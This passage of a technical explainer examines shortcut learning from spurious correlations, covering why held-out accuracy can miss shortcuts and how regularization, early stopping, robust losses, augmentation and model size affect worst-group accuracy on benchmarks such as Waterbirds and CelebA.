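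In Li's two-feature model, the spurious feature helps predict the label even when the core feature is known. With the earlier strengths of 0.55 for the core feature and 0.80 for the spurious feature, when the core feature is +1, the label is +1 in 97% of examples if the spurious feature agrees and in only 28% if it disagrees. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the label is +1 whenever the core feature is +1, whether or not the spurious feature agrees.

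When the shortcut adds information, the best possible classifier for the training distribution uses it, so training will favour it even with unlimited data from that distribution. Neither simplicity bias nor memorization is needed to explain why a model learns it. Puli and colleagues place the linear models of Sagawa and colleagues and of Wald and colleagues in this category. Memorization still matters in such cases because it can undo corrections such as reweighting.

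Noise in the inputs can have a similar effect, as Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found for linear networks. They assume so much data that accidents of the sample disappear, and they use squared error as the loss. The inputs fall into clusters, most of them containing examples that follow the shortcut. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions and their centres have size 1, the best classifier gives each cluster's direction a weight of

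share of the data / (share of the data + variance within clusters)

With a noise variance of 1, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With a noise variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. The larger cluster's advantage comes mostly from the noise. Lim and colleagues show that this advantage can persist under margin control, and they conclude that the preference for large margins isn't the only major cause of shortcuts.

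If the shortcut adds no information, the best possible classifier ignores it. Whether a trained model also ignores it depends on the optimizer, the sample size and how much the model can memorize. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the role of sample size by treating learning as data compression. The learner minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and then the labels given that rule. The background rule is wrong for 5% of the photographs, so correcting it takes about 0.29 bits per photograph. If a perfect animal rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would reduce the total only for datasets of more than about 3,500 photographs. In experiments on partly synthetic data, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

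| Setting | Does the shortcut add information? | Can the model memorize exceptions? | Rule it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's two-feature model, with the stronger spurious feature | Yes | No | The shortcut, however much data there is |
| Linear model of Sagawa and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The shortcut, even with reweighting |
| Digits and photographs of Shah and colleagues | No | There are none | The shortcut |
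| Perfect core feature, Bayat and colleagues | No | Only with example-specific features | The shortcut with those features, the core feature without them |
| Perfect core feature, Puli and colleagues | No | Yes, with ordinary training | The shortcut with ordinary training, the core feature with margin control |

It is harder to tell whether a real dataset has a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. In Waterbirds, a bird's body determines its label, but if the bird is small or partly hidden, the background may still help a network guess. Puli and colleagues note that some comments in CivilComments have ambiguous labels, so that dataset may have no perfect core feature.

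### An experiment to separate the two views

Comparing two copies of the same network would show how much memorization contributes to shortcut learning. Both would train for the same number of steps on data with a perfect core feature, an easier shortcut and a fixed share of exceptions to it, such as 5%. The first copy would get new examples at every step, so it would gain nothing by memorizing them. The second would go through a fixed training set repeatedly. If both copies kept failing on new exceptions, the shortcut's early lead would be enough to explain why the network relies on it. If only the second copy kept failing, memorization would be preserving the shortcut.

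*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses training in which every example is new. The label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input matches the label in most examples and serves as the shortcut. A small network learned the shortcut first, and its reliance on the shortcut grew exponentially. Memorization cannot have caused this, since no example appeared twice.

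Whether the shortcut lasted depended on how common the exceptions were. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. This happens even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn the intended rule without a shortcut present. When exceptions were a constant share of the data, preliminary evidence suggested that the network eventually learned the intended rule too, but kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. The order of learning can therefore create a shortcut without memorization, but it may not be enough to preserve one when exceptions keep appearing.

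Training a third copy of the network could test whether the order of learning matters. This copy would first train on data in which the shortcut was useless, and then on the same fixed training set as the second copy. If it still adopted the shortcut, it could not be doing so because it learned the shortcut first. In theory, the starting point makes no difference in the long run for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on data they can fit perfectly. Deep networks have no such guarantee, so the order could have a lasting effect on them.

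## Whether held-out accuracy can reveal a shortcut

Most developers first look for a shortcut by checking accuracy on held-out data, but researchers disagree about how much this can reveal. Geirhos and colleagues and Dagaev and colleagues hold that i.i.d. data cannot separate a shortcut from the intended rule, because both rules score well on it. Bayat and colleagues, however, describe networks that memorize the exceptions to a shortcut in their training set and then get new exceptions wrong. An i.i.d. held-out set can contain new exceptions, so these errors can lower held-out accuracy.

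Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) quotes a definition of spurious correlations as those that hold in "training but not in test data". By that definition, a test set always exposes a shortcut. Other researchers define them as correlations that stop being predictive when the distribution shifts, and an i.i.d. test set involves no shift. The rest of the disagreement is about whether the data contain exceptions to the shortcut and whether anyone examines them separately.

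### Data with and without exceptions

If the data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, as with the stars and moons, the shortcut and the intended rule agree on every example. No i.i.d. held-out set, however large, can then separate them. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls this a perfect spurious correlation, in which some combinations of label and spurious feature never occur in training.

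In the cow-and-camel set, 5% of the photographs are exceptions, so the two rules disagree on about 5% of the held-out set. The background rule scores 95% there and a perfect animal rule scores 100%. A developer who could compare the two scores would choose correctly, but developers usually have only one model and one score. A model that recognizes animals but misjudges 5% of them because of blur would also score 95%. Scoring the exceptions separately distinguishes this model from the background rule, because the background rule gets all of the ordinary photographs and none of the exceptions right, while the animal model gets about 95% of each right.

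Exceptions to a shortcut used to test for it must come from outside the training set, since a model may have memorized those inside it. The ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence on Waterbirds had a gap between training and test accuracy of 2.7 percentage points on average and 40 points in the worst group.

Held-out accuracy is little better at revealing a shortcut when exceptions to it are very rare than when there are none. If one photograph in 10,000 has the wrong background, a held-out set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such photographs.

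A model can also depend on a feature that never varies in its training data. In an example from *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), a model trained on faces with black hair becomes less confident when the hair is grey. The data contains no exceptions to look for, so dividing the held-out set into groups would not reveal the dependence.

### What the average leaves out

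Waterbirds and CelebA both contain exceptions, and the standard results show how thoroughly an average can hide them. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, give these figures for ordinary ERM:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 62.6% | 34.7 |
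| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.7% | 47.2 |

The measurements predate the paper by Jo and colleagues, who took most of their baseline results from earlier work. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) reports the same numbers, as does *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), by three of the same researchers, which explains that the averages weight each group by its share of the training set.

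With those weights, errors on the smallest groups barely change the average. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. If a model got 62.6% of them right and made no other mistakes, its weighted average would be 99.6%. Blond men are 0.9% of the CelebA training set, and getting just over half of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a point.

A model's average accuracy can change a lot depending on how its groups are weighted. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), ERM on Waterbirds averaged 98.08% when the four groups were weighted by their share of the training data and 88.09% when they were weighted equally. Accuracy in the worst group was 70.65%.

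Measuring worst-group accuracy takes more data than measuring an average. If a developer set aside a random fifth of the Waterbirds training photographs, only about 11 of those photographs would show waterbirds on land. If a model's true accuracy on that group were 62.6%, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about 15 percentage points. The official test set has 642 such photographs, which reduces the typical error to about 2 points.

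Sagawa and colleagues could build a test set like that because they pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves. They also split each kind of bird equally between land and water in the validation set. They note that in practice a validation set would probably be as skewed as the training set, which would make choices based on worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

### Models that tie on held-out data

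Two models can have the same held-out accuracy and still behave differently on other data, even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Researchers call a task underspecified when the training data and objective do not determine which of these models training will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues examined this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

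A well-known example involves BERT, a language model that developers adapt to particular tasks by further training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained it repeatedly on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, using different random seeds. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) summarizes their finding that the models had similar accuracy on MultiNLI but varied widely on a stress test called HANS.

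HANS consists of sentence pairs on which simple cues mislead. For instance, "the judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge" contain the same words, but neither implies the other. If such pairs made up 0.5% of an i.i.d. held-out set, a model that solved all of them would score only half a percentage point higher than one that solved none, a difference a developer could easily mistake for noise.

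### Choosing a model by validation accuracy

When models have the same validation accuracy, selecting by that measure leaves the choice to chance. Validation accuracy can also be higher for a model that uses the shortcut. In coloured MNIST, for example, the task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the version that Jo and colleagues use, colour matches the label in 80% of the training images, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. A model that identifies every digit correctly therefore agrees with only 75% of the labels, while one that uses only colour agrees with 80%.

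| Rule | Colours as in training | Colours balanced | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 80% | 50% | about 10% |
| Go by digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

On an i.i.d. validation set, the colour rule would score 5 points higher, so a developer would choose it. If colours were balanced in the validation set, the developer would choose the other rule. Jo and colleagues use a balanced validation set and a test set with the correlation reversed. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) averages 12.9% accuracy on that test set. This must be a plain average over the test images, because a model that relied mostly on colour would score about 80% if the average were weighted to match the training distribution.

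A stronger correlation between a shortcut and the label can make a model that relies on the shortcut look more accurate. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour matched the label in up to 98% of training examples. A model trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) then approached 99% accuracy in training, but its accuracy fell to 14% when the correlation was reversed. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both the training data and the reversed data. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a similar but smaller effect with photographs of trucks and buses. Raising the share of white trucks from 75% to 90% raised accuracy on trucks by 4.2%, but lowered precision on trucks in an unbiased test set by 21%.

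In these cases, researchers planted or strengthened the correlation. Teney and colleagues looked for the same conflict in existing datasets, starting with Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. They took ten networks trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten further seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. They trained another 24,000 last layers with a method that encourages copies of a model to rely on different features.

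For most of the ten networks, i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy rose together up to a point. Beyond it, models with higher i.i.d. accuracy tended to have lower o.o.d. accuracy. Among the ordinary models, this pattern came mainly from differences in the number of training passes. A developer who kept the version with the best validation score could therefore choose one that performs worse at a new hospital.

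Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns between i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy in four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, where models with higher i.i.d. accuracy often had lower worst-group accuracy. Another contained abstracts of research papers, with training and o.o.d. data from different periods.

Earlier studies had rarely reported such patterns, and Teney and colleagues think this is partly because of how those studies selected models. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary Camelyon17 models with ten passes, and pooled all ten networks, the inverse pattern disappeared. The remaining models had similar i.i.d. accuracy but widely varying o.o.d. accuracy. Some studies go further and keep only the models with the best i.i.d. accuracy, which removes the models that would reveal a conflict between i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking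 accuracy on several distributions, though they cannot say how common the conflict is.

### Evidence that the two accuracies rise together

On many benchmarks, models with higher i.i.d. accuracy also have higher o.o.d. accuracy. This pattern is weak evidence for some researchers' conclusion that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice, because it only compares models with one another. If all the models relied on the background to the same degree, those better at recognizing animals would do better on both tests, but all of them might still mislabel most cows on sand.

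Average o.o.d. accuracy can also combine images on which the shortcut helps with images on which it hurts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy was 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the test images that made this correlation as low as possible, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which it was −0.60.

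A search for negative correlations tends to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset with one group of models and checked it with another. Random subsets still showed a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, which suggests that the search did not just collect difficult or mislabelled images.

These subsets varied greatly in size. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation held only 6% of the test images. The negative correlations show that a good overall o.o.d. score can coexist with a large group of cases on which the models that look best do worst, but they do not prove that the models rely on a particular shortcut.

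### Out-of-distribution tests that share the shortcut

An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new data. If the spurious feature still correlates with the label there, a model can score well by relying on it, just as it can on an i.i.d. test.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using question-answering models that select the words in a passage that answer a question. Models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task, have several known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase near words that also appear in the question.

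To measure reliance on a shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues divided SQuAD's validation set into questions that the shortcut can answer and questions that it cannot. The larger the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second, the more a model relies on the shortcut. The measurement uses only i.i.d. data, which supports the view that held-out errors can reveal a shortcut if someone already knows which shortcut to look for.

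One study ranked a set of models by average reliance on five shortcuts, then by accuracy on SQuAD and on five o.o.d. datasets. It compared each accuracy ranking with the shortcut ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.70 for i.i.d. accuracy on SQuAD and somewhat higher for three of the o.o.d. datasets, including NewsQA at 0.75. It was much lower for the other two, at 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. The model with the highest accuracy on NewsQA relied on shortcuts 23% more than the most robust model, even though the NewsQA and shortcut rankings agreed fairly well overall.

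Shared shortcuts explain part of this. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on SearchQA, its accuracy fell by an average of 16.2% on questions that could not be answered with SQuAD's shortcuts, compared with 3.2% for a model trained on SQuAD. The same shortcuts evidently work even better on SearchQA. But training on TriviaQA produced almost as large a drop, and TriviaQA ranked models by their reliance on shortcuts better than any other out-of-distribution dataset did. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual formatting of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also affects the rankings.

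Accuracy on held-out images can also depend on a shortcut. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) treated each photograph as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry large shapes to fine ones that carry texture. For every ImageNet category, they searched for a small set of patterns, about 5% of the total, that would be enough for a trained network to recognize the category. A ResNet-18 network recognized 66% of the complete "window screen" photographs, but 94% when only the selected patterns were kept.

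Most of these shortcuts corresponded to texture. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects to photographs, networks generally did better on categories with a texture shortcut than on the others. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and toys, they did worse on those categories. ImageNet-C mostly preserves texture, so a developer who used only that test would conclude that the shortcut made the network more robust, which might be true for a system that will only process photographs.

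It is hard to know whether a test is out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) for models trained on vast web collections. CLIP, which is trained on images and their captions, does very well on the usual o.o.d. benchmarks. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that CLIP's training data may already have included similar images, but does not measure the overlap.

### When memorization passes the held-out test

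Held-out accuracy can also fail to reveal memorization. Suppose the 1,000 photographs show only 100 animals, ten times each, and a developer holds out 200 photographs at random. Almost every held-out photograph then has another picture of the same animal in the training set, because the chance that all nine others were held out too is less than one in a million. Even if someone had labelled each animal by coin toss, a model that copied the label of the most similar training photograph could score close to 100% on the held-out photographs, but it would score about 50% on new animals.

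Leakage occurs in medical data when a random split puts scans of the same patient in both the training and test sets, since a model can then recognize the patient instead of the disease. The leave-one-out score also fails to detect this, because removing one photograph of an animal hardly changes the model's prediction while eight or nine others remain in the training set. To detect this kind of memorization, a developer has to leave out every image of the animal or patient.

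In Feldman and Zhang's experiment on CIFAR-100, removing the memorized training images that had matches in the test set lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 points. Leakage accounts for only part of that loss, because only the closest matches were near-duplicates or came from the same series. Similar leakage occurs in language models when benchmark questions appear in their training text.

Reusing a test set produces a different error. Suppose 100 models each have a true accuracy of 90% and make their mistakes independently. On a test set of 1,000 images, the best model will score about 92.4% by luck. A developer who keeps that model and reports its score has overfitted to the test set, even though no model trained on the test images. With 10,000 test images, the best score would be only about 90.8%.

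A fresh sample from the same distribution would expose this error, because the luck would not carry over. It would not expose leakage if the new images showed the same patients or animals as the training images. The new ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues was close to such a sample, and it showed little sign of this error. The models with the highest scores on the old test set tended to lose the least accuracy on the new one, although luck should have inflated their scores the most.

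### Matching the held-out data to the failure

No single held-out set can reveal all these problems, because each shows up only when the held-out data differ from the training data in a particular way.

| Failure | Held-out data that can detect it | Data that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the training sample | New, independent examples from the same distribution | The training set |
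| Memorization of patients, animals or near-duplicates | Patients or animals absent from training, with near-duplicates removed | A random split of the images |
| Overfitting to a reused test set | A fresh sample that played no part in choosing the model | The old test set |
| Learning a systematic labelling mistake | Held-out examples with carefully rechecked labels | Held-out examples with labels from the same source |
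| A shortcut with exceptions in the data | Enough held-out exceptions, scored separately | An average over i.i.d. data |
| A shortcut without exceptions in the data | O.o.d. data in which the spurious feature no longer goes with the label | Any i.i.d. set, and o.o.d. data that share the shortcut |

Scoring exceptions separately requires someone to identify them, but a balanced held-out set can provide much of the same benefit without those labels. Jo and colleagues tested this with their method, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble a chosen set of validation examples. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% when they used group labels to choose those examples and to select the final model. Worst-group accuracy was still 89.3% when they used no group labels, chose the whole validation set, and selected the model by its average accuracy on that set. However,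 that validation set has almost equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, and a developer who had never suspected that the model might rely on the background would have had no reason to balance it that way.

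## Whether regularization, early stopping or model size help

When a model does worse on new data than in training, developers usually try a stronger penalty on its weights, fewer passes through the data or a different size of network. These remedies suit overfitting and label noise because most of them make it harder for a model to fit examples that don't match the common pattern, such as those with wrong labels. But this also makes it harder to fit the exceptions to a shortcut, which are the only training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

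### Weight decay

Weight decay, also called a ridge or L2 penalty, penalizes the sum of squared weights. It reduces overfitting because memorizing a photograph takes extra weight that helps only with that photograph, while weight on a shared feature helps with hundreds.

A background is also a shared feature, and a penalty can increase a model's reliance on it. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove this for linear regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They measure reliance by keeping an input's spurious feature, replacing its core feature with an unrelated one and checking whether the output still correlates with the original label. For example, they might paste a truck over the boat in a photograph with a blue background. If the label depends only on the core feature and there are more examples than input features, regression without a penalty has zero reliance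 on average, and adding a penalty creates some reliance.

To see why, suppose that the animal always determines the label, the background matches it in 95% of photographs and the training data are unlimited. Ridge regression then gives the two features the following influence on the prediction:

| Penalty | Animal, features of equal size | Background, features of equal size | Animal, background five times as large | Background, five times as large |
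|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

Splitting the weight between two correlated features lowers the sum of squared weights. Two weights of 0.5 have a sum of squares of 0.5, while a single weight of 1 has a sum of 1, and the predictions agree on 95% of photographs. When the features are of equal size, the animal has more influence than the background at every penalty, so it still decides the answer. When the background feature is five times as large, it needs less weight for the same effect, and once the penalty exceeds about 0.22, it decides the answer whenever the two features disagree.

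With noisy data and a limited sample, some regularization penalty usually lowers the error on new data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough examples per feature, the penalty with the lowest i.i.d. test loss lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature still rises as the penalty grows. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data will therefore get a model with some of this reliance. A very heavy penalty reduces the reliance again, but only by shrinking all the predictions towards zero. The proof assumes normally distributed data and uncorrelated core features, though experiments on coloured digits showed a similar pattern.

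Strong weight decay made image networks trained with ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) worse on exceptions. In 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 37.8% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy also fell, from 100% to 35.7%, so the networks no longer memorized the exceptions, but they didn't learn the intended rule either. Average test accuracy on CelebA rose by a point, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the drop in the worst group.

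Milder penalties can help a little. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that the best weight decay setting raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about 5 points compared with no weight decay. They then replaced each network's last layer with one trained on a small held-out set with groups of equal size, a procedure called deep feature reweighting (DFR). After DFR, the network trained without weight decay performed best. Weight decay had evidently changed how the last layer weighted the features, without improving the network's representation of hair colour.

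The effect also depends on what the penalty applies to. *Elastic Representation* (2025) penalizes a network's internal representation of the images, and reports much higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA than weight decay gives, with little loss in average accuracy.

### Early stopping

Early stopping helps with label noise because networks tend to learn shared patterns before they memorize individual mistakes. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 40% of the labels. The network at first predicted the true category for many of the mislabelled photographs, but later memorized the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier with many input dimensions goes through the same two stages.

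The reason is a change in which examples dominate training. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cow and camel photographs have wrong labels.

1. At the start, the model gives both labels a probability of 50%, so every photograph pushes on the weights with a size of 0.5. The 800 correct labels push the animal's weight up by a total of 400, and the 200 wrong ones push it down by 100.
2. As the model learns to recognize the animals, the correct labels push less and the wrong ones push more. At 80% confidence in the true animal, both totals are 160 and cancel out.
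3. From then on, training can lower the loss only by fitting details of single photographs, including the mislabelled ones.

Stopping near the second step keeps the animal rule and leaves the wrong labels unfitted. But if the labels are correct and the model learns the background first, the 50 exceptions take the place of the wrong labels, and the updates to the background's weight cancel out at 95% confidence. Stopping there keeps the background rule and ends training while the exceptions are still increasing the animal's weight.

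Real networks go through such a period. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained networks on coloured digits and on photographs in which each type of visual distortion usually appeared with one category. The loss on ordinary examples quickly fell towards zero. The loss on exceptions rose at first and began to fall only once the loss on ordinary examples was almost zero.

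This happened only when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the core feature. When colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, a network trained to identify the digit got 50.34% right on test images with balanced colours, compared with 96.41% for a network trained on balanced colours. When the task was to identify the colour and the digit was the spurious feature, accuracy was 99.97%. Early stopping should therefore do less harm when the intended rule is easier to learn.

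In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, stopping ERM after a small fixed number of passes over the training data gave a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, far below full training, but made almost no difference on MultiNLI. When they chose the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy and also tuned the weight penalty, ERM reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, only 4 to 7 points above full training.

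Some methods for noisy labels do more than stop training early. Liu and colleagues add a term to the loss that pulls the model towards its own earlier predictions, which keeps correctly labelled examples influential and cancels the effect of wrong labels. If the model's early prediction for a cow on sand was "camel", this term would work against the correct label.

### A loss that resists wrong labels

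Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a family of losses that are less sensitive to mislabelled examples. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, generalized cross-entropy (GCE) is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. For larger q, the loss no longer grows without limit when the model strongly disagrees with a label. Nam and colleagues used GCE for the opposite purpose, to train a model that relies on a shortcut as much as possible. The arithmetic shows why one loss can do both:

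1. With ordinary cross-entropy, an example pushes on the model's scores with a size of 1 − p. An example with p = 0.95 pushes with 0.05, and one with p = 0.05 pushes with 0.95.
2. GCE multiplies each push by p^q. With q = 0.7, the multiplier is about 0.96 for the first example and 0.12 for the second.
3. Suppose that a model recognizes animals with 95% confidence and 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. With cross-entropy, the correct and the wrong labels each push with a total of 47.5. With GCE, the totals are about 46 and 6, so the model goes on learning the animals and has little reason to memorize the mistakes.
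4. Suppose instead that every label is correct, but the model has learned the background with 95% confidence. The 50 exceptions now have p = 0.05. The totals are again 46 and 6, and the model becomes still more confident in the background.

The formula contains only the probability of the recorded label, so when the label and the model disagree, it treats the case the same way whichever is wrong. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) uses GCE to capture the source of an X-ray quickly when the task is to detect pneumonia.

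Nam and colleagues train a second network alongside the deliberately biased one and weight each of its training examples by

biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + second network's loss)

If the second network still gives the correct label a probability of 50%, a cow on sand gets a weight of about 0.81 and a cow on grass about 0.07, so each exception counts about 12 times as much as an ordinary photograph in its training.

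The two-network method depends on the biased network doing badly on the exceptions. When colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, accuracy on images with balanced colours was 50.34% for ordinary training, 49.90% for the two-network method with ordinary cross-entropy and 74.01% for the same method with GCE. With ordinary cross-entropy, the biased network also partly learned the digits, so its loss was a poor guide to which images were exceptions. With GCE, it did little better than random guessing on the exceptions. This suggests that a developer who used GCE to handle noisy labels in a dataset with an easy shortcut could end up with a network that relies on the shortcut.

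### Data augmentation

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its examples, such as cropped or flipped photographs. The details change from copy to copy, which makes them harder to memorize. A shortcut still works after any alteration that leaves the spurious feature in place, and some alterations damage the core feature more than the spurious one.

Izmailov and colleagues found that Random Erasing, which blanks out a block of each image, lowered worst-group accuracy after DFR on Waterbirds. They suggest that it encourages the network to use the background, because a block can easily cover a whole bird but rarely a whole background. Their supporting evidence is weak, since a classifier predicted the background from the network's features with 91.8% worst-group accuracy after Random Erasing and 91.4% without augmentation, a difference within the variation between runs.

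Of the augmentation policies Izmailov and colleagues compared, AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of the same image, did best on all four image datasets. Training without augmentation was nearly as good on three of them. MixUp, which blends two different images and their labels, helped on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on a set of satellite photographs its worst-group accuracy after DFR was 30%, compared with 42% without augmentation. They think blending such detailed images made the task too hard, which would be a different problem from relying on a shortcut.

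*For Better or For Worse?* (2024) shows more directly how blending can favour a shortcut. The researchers trained logistic regression on images in which one colour value of the top left pixel identified the label. They made this value very small, so that using it required large weights, which weight decay discourages. MixUp and label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, both produced classifiers that used only that value. In theory, these methods favour features that vary little within a category, and the planted value was the same for every image in a category.

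More augmentation doesn't necessarily solve the problem on larger datasets. *Corner Cases* (2025) compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without augmentation with one trained using a recipe that combined four methods, including MixUp and random erasing. The recipe raised accuracy on three of the four groups of test images and lowered it on the fourth, for objects of every size.

### Larger and pretrained models

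Most of the evidence that larger models do harm comes from training that gives exceptions extra weight, as in the CelebA experiment where very wide networks lost the benefit of reweighting. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ERM instead, for the case where the developer doesn't know which examples are exceptions. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, trained every model until it fitted the training set, and tested on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two tasks from CelebA.

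Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of these settings. Networks trained from scratch had about the same worst-group error at every size. Among networks pretrained on another large dataset, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a ResNet18.

The two sets of results are compatible, because small models trained with ERM have no advantage that would disappear with increasing size. Pham and colleagues still recommend group DRO when group labels are available, because it generally achieved better worst-group accuracy than ERM.

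Bombari and Mondelli offer a possible reason why size makes so little difference under ERM. They study a model that passes its inputs through many fixed random features and trains only the final weights. When this model has far more features than training examples, its predictions nearly match those of linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if the developer sets no penalty. This built-in penalty creates some reliance on the spurious feature. The penalty depends on the input dimension, the sample size and the shape of the random features, but hardly at all on their number, so making a very wide model wider should change little. Deep networks also learn their features, so the result may not carry over to them.

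Pretraining can help because a network may already represent the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained only a new last layer on balanced Waterbirds data, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. When they trained the whole network on Waterbirds before refitting the last layer, accuracy rose to 92.9%. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, reached 94% without further training of its features. The gains that Pham and colleagues saw on Waterbirds may therefore come partly from bird features learned in pretraining. They don't show that larger networks generally rely less on shortcuts.

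More recent evidence on large pretrained models is mixed. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, without further training. In one test, UrbanCars, the model must classify a car as an urban or a country type when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can point to the wrong answer. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

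Larger models are often trained on better data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Across 26 such comparisons, the larger model was on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet and 4.2 points less accurate on the worst group of UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with worst-group accuracy rising in 12 comparisons and falling in 13. In one model family, it went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as the models grew. These results are better evidence that increasing model size is an unreliable remedy than that it does harm. The models had at most 3.6 billion parameters.

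The amount and quality of training data mattered more. Models trained on a curated set of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an uncurated set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to curation alone, although the two sets of models may also have differed in architecture.

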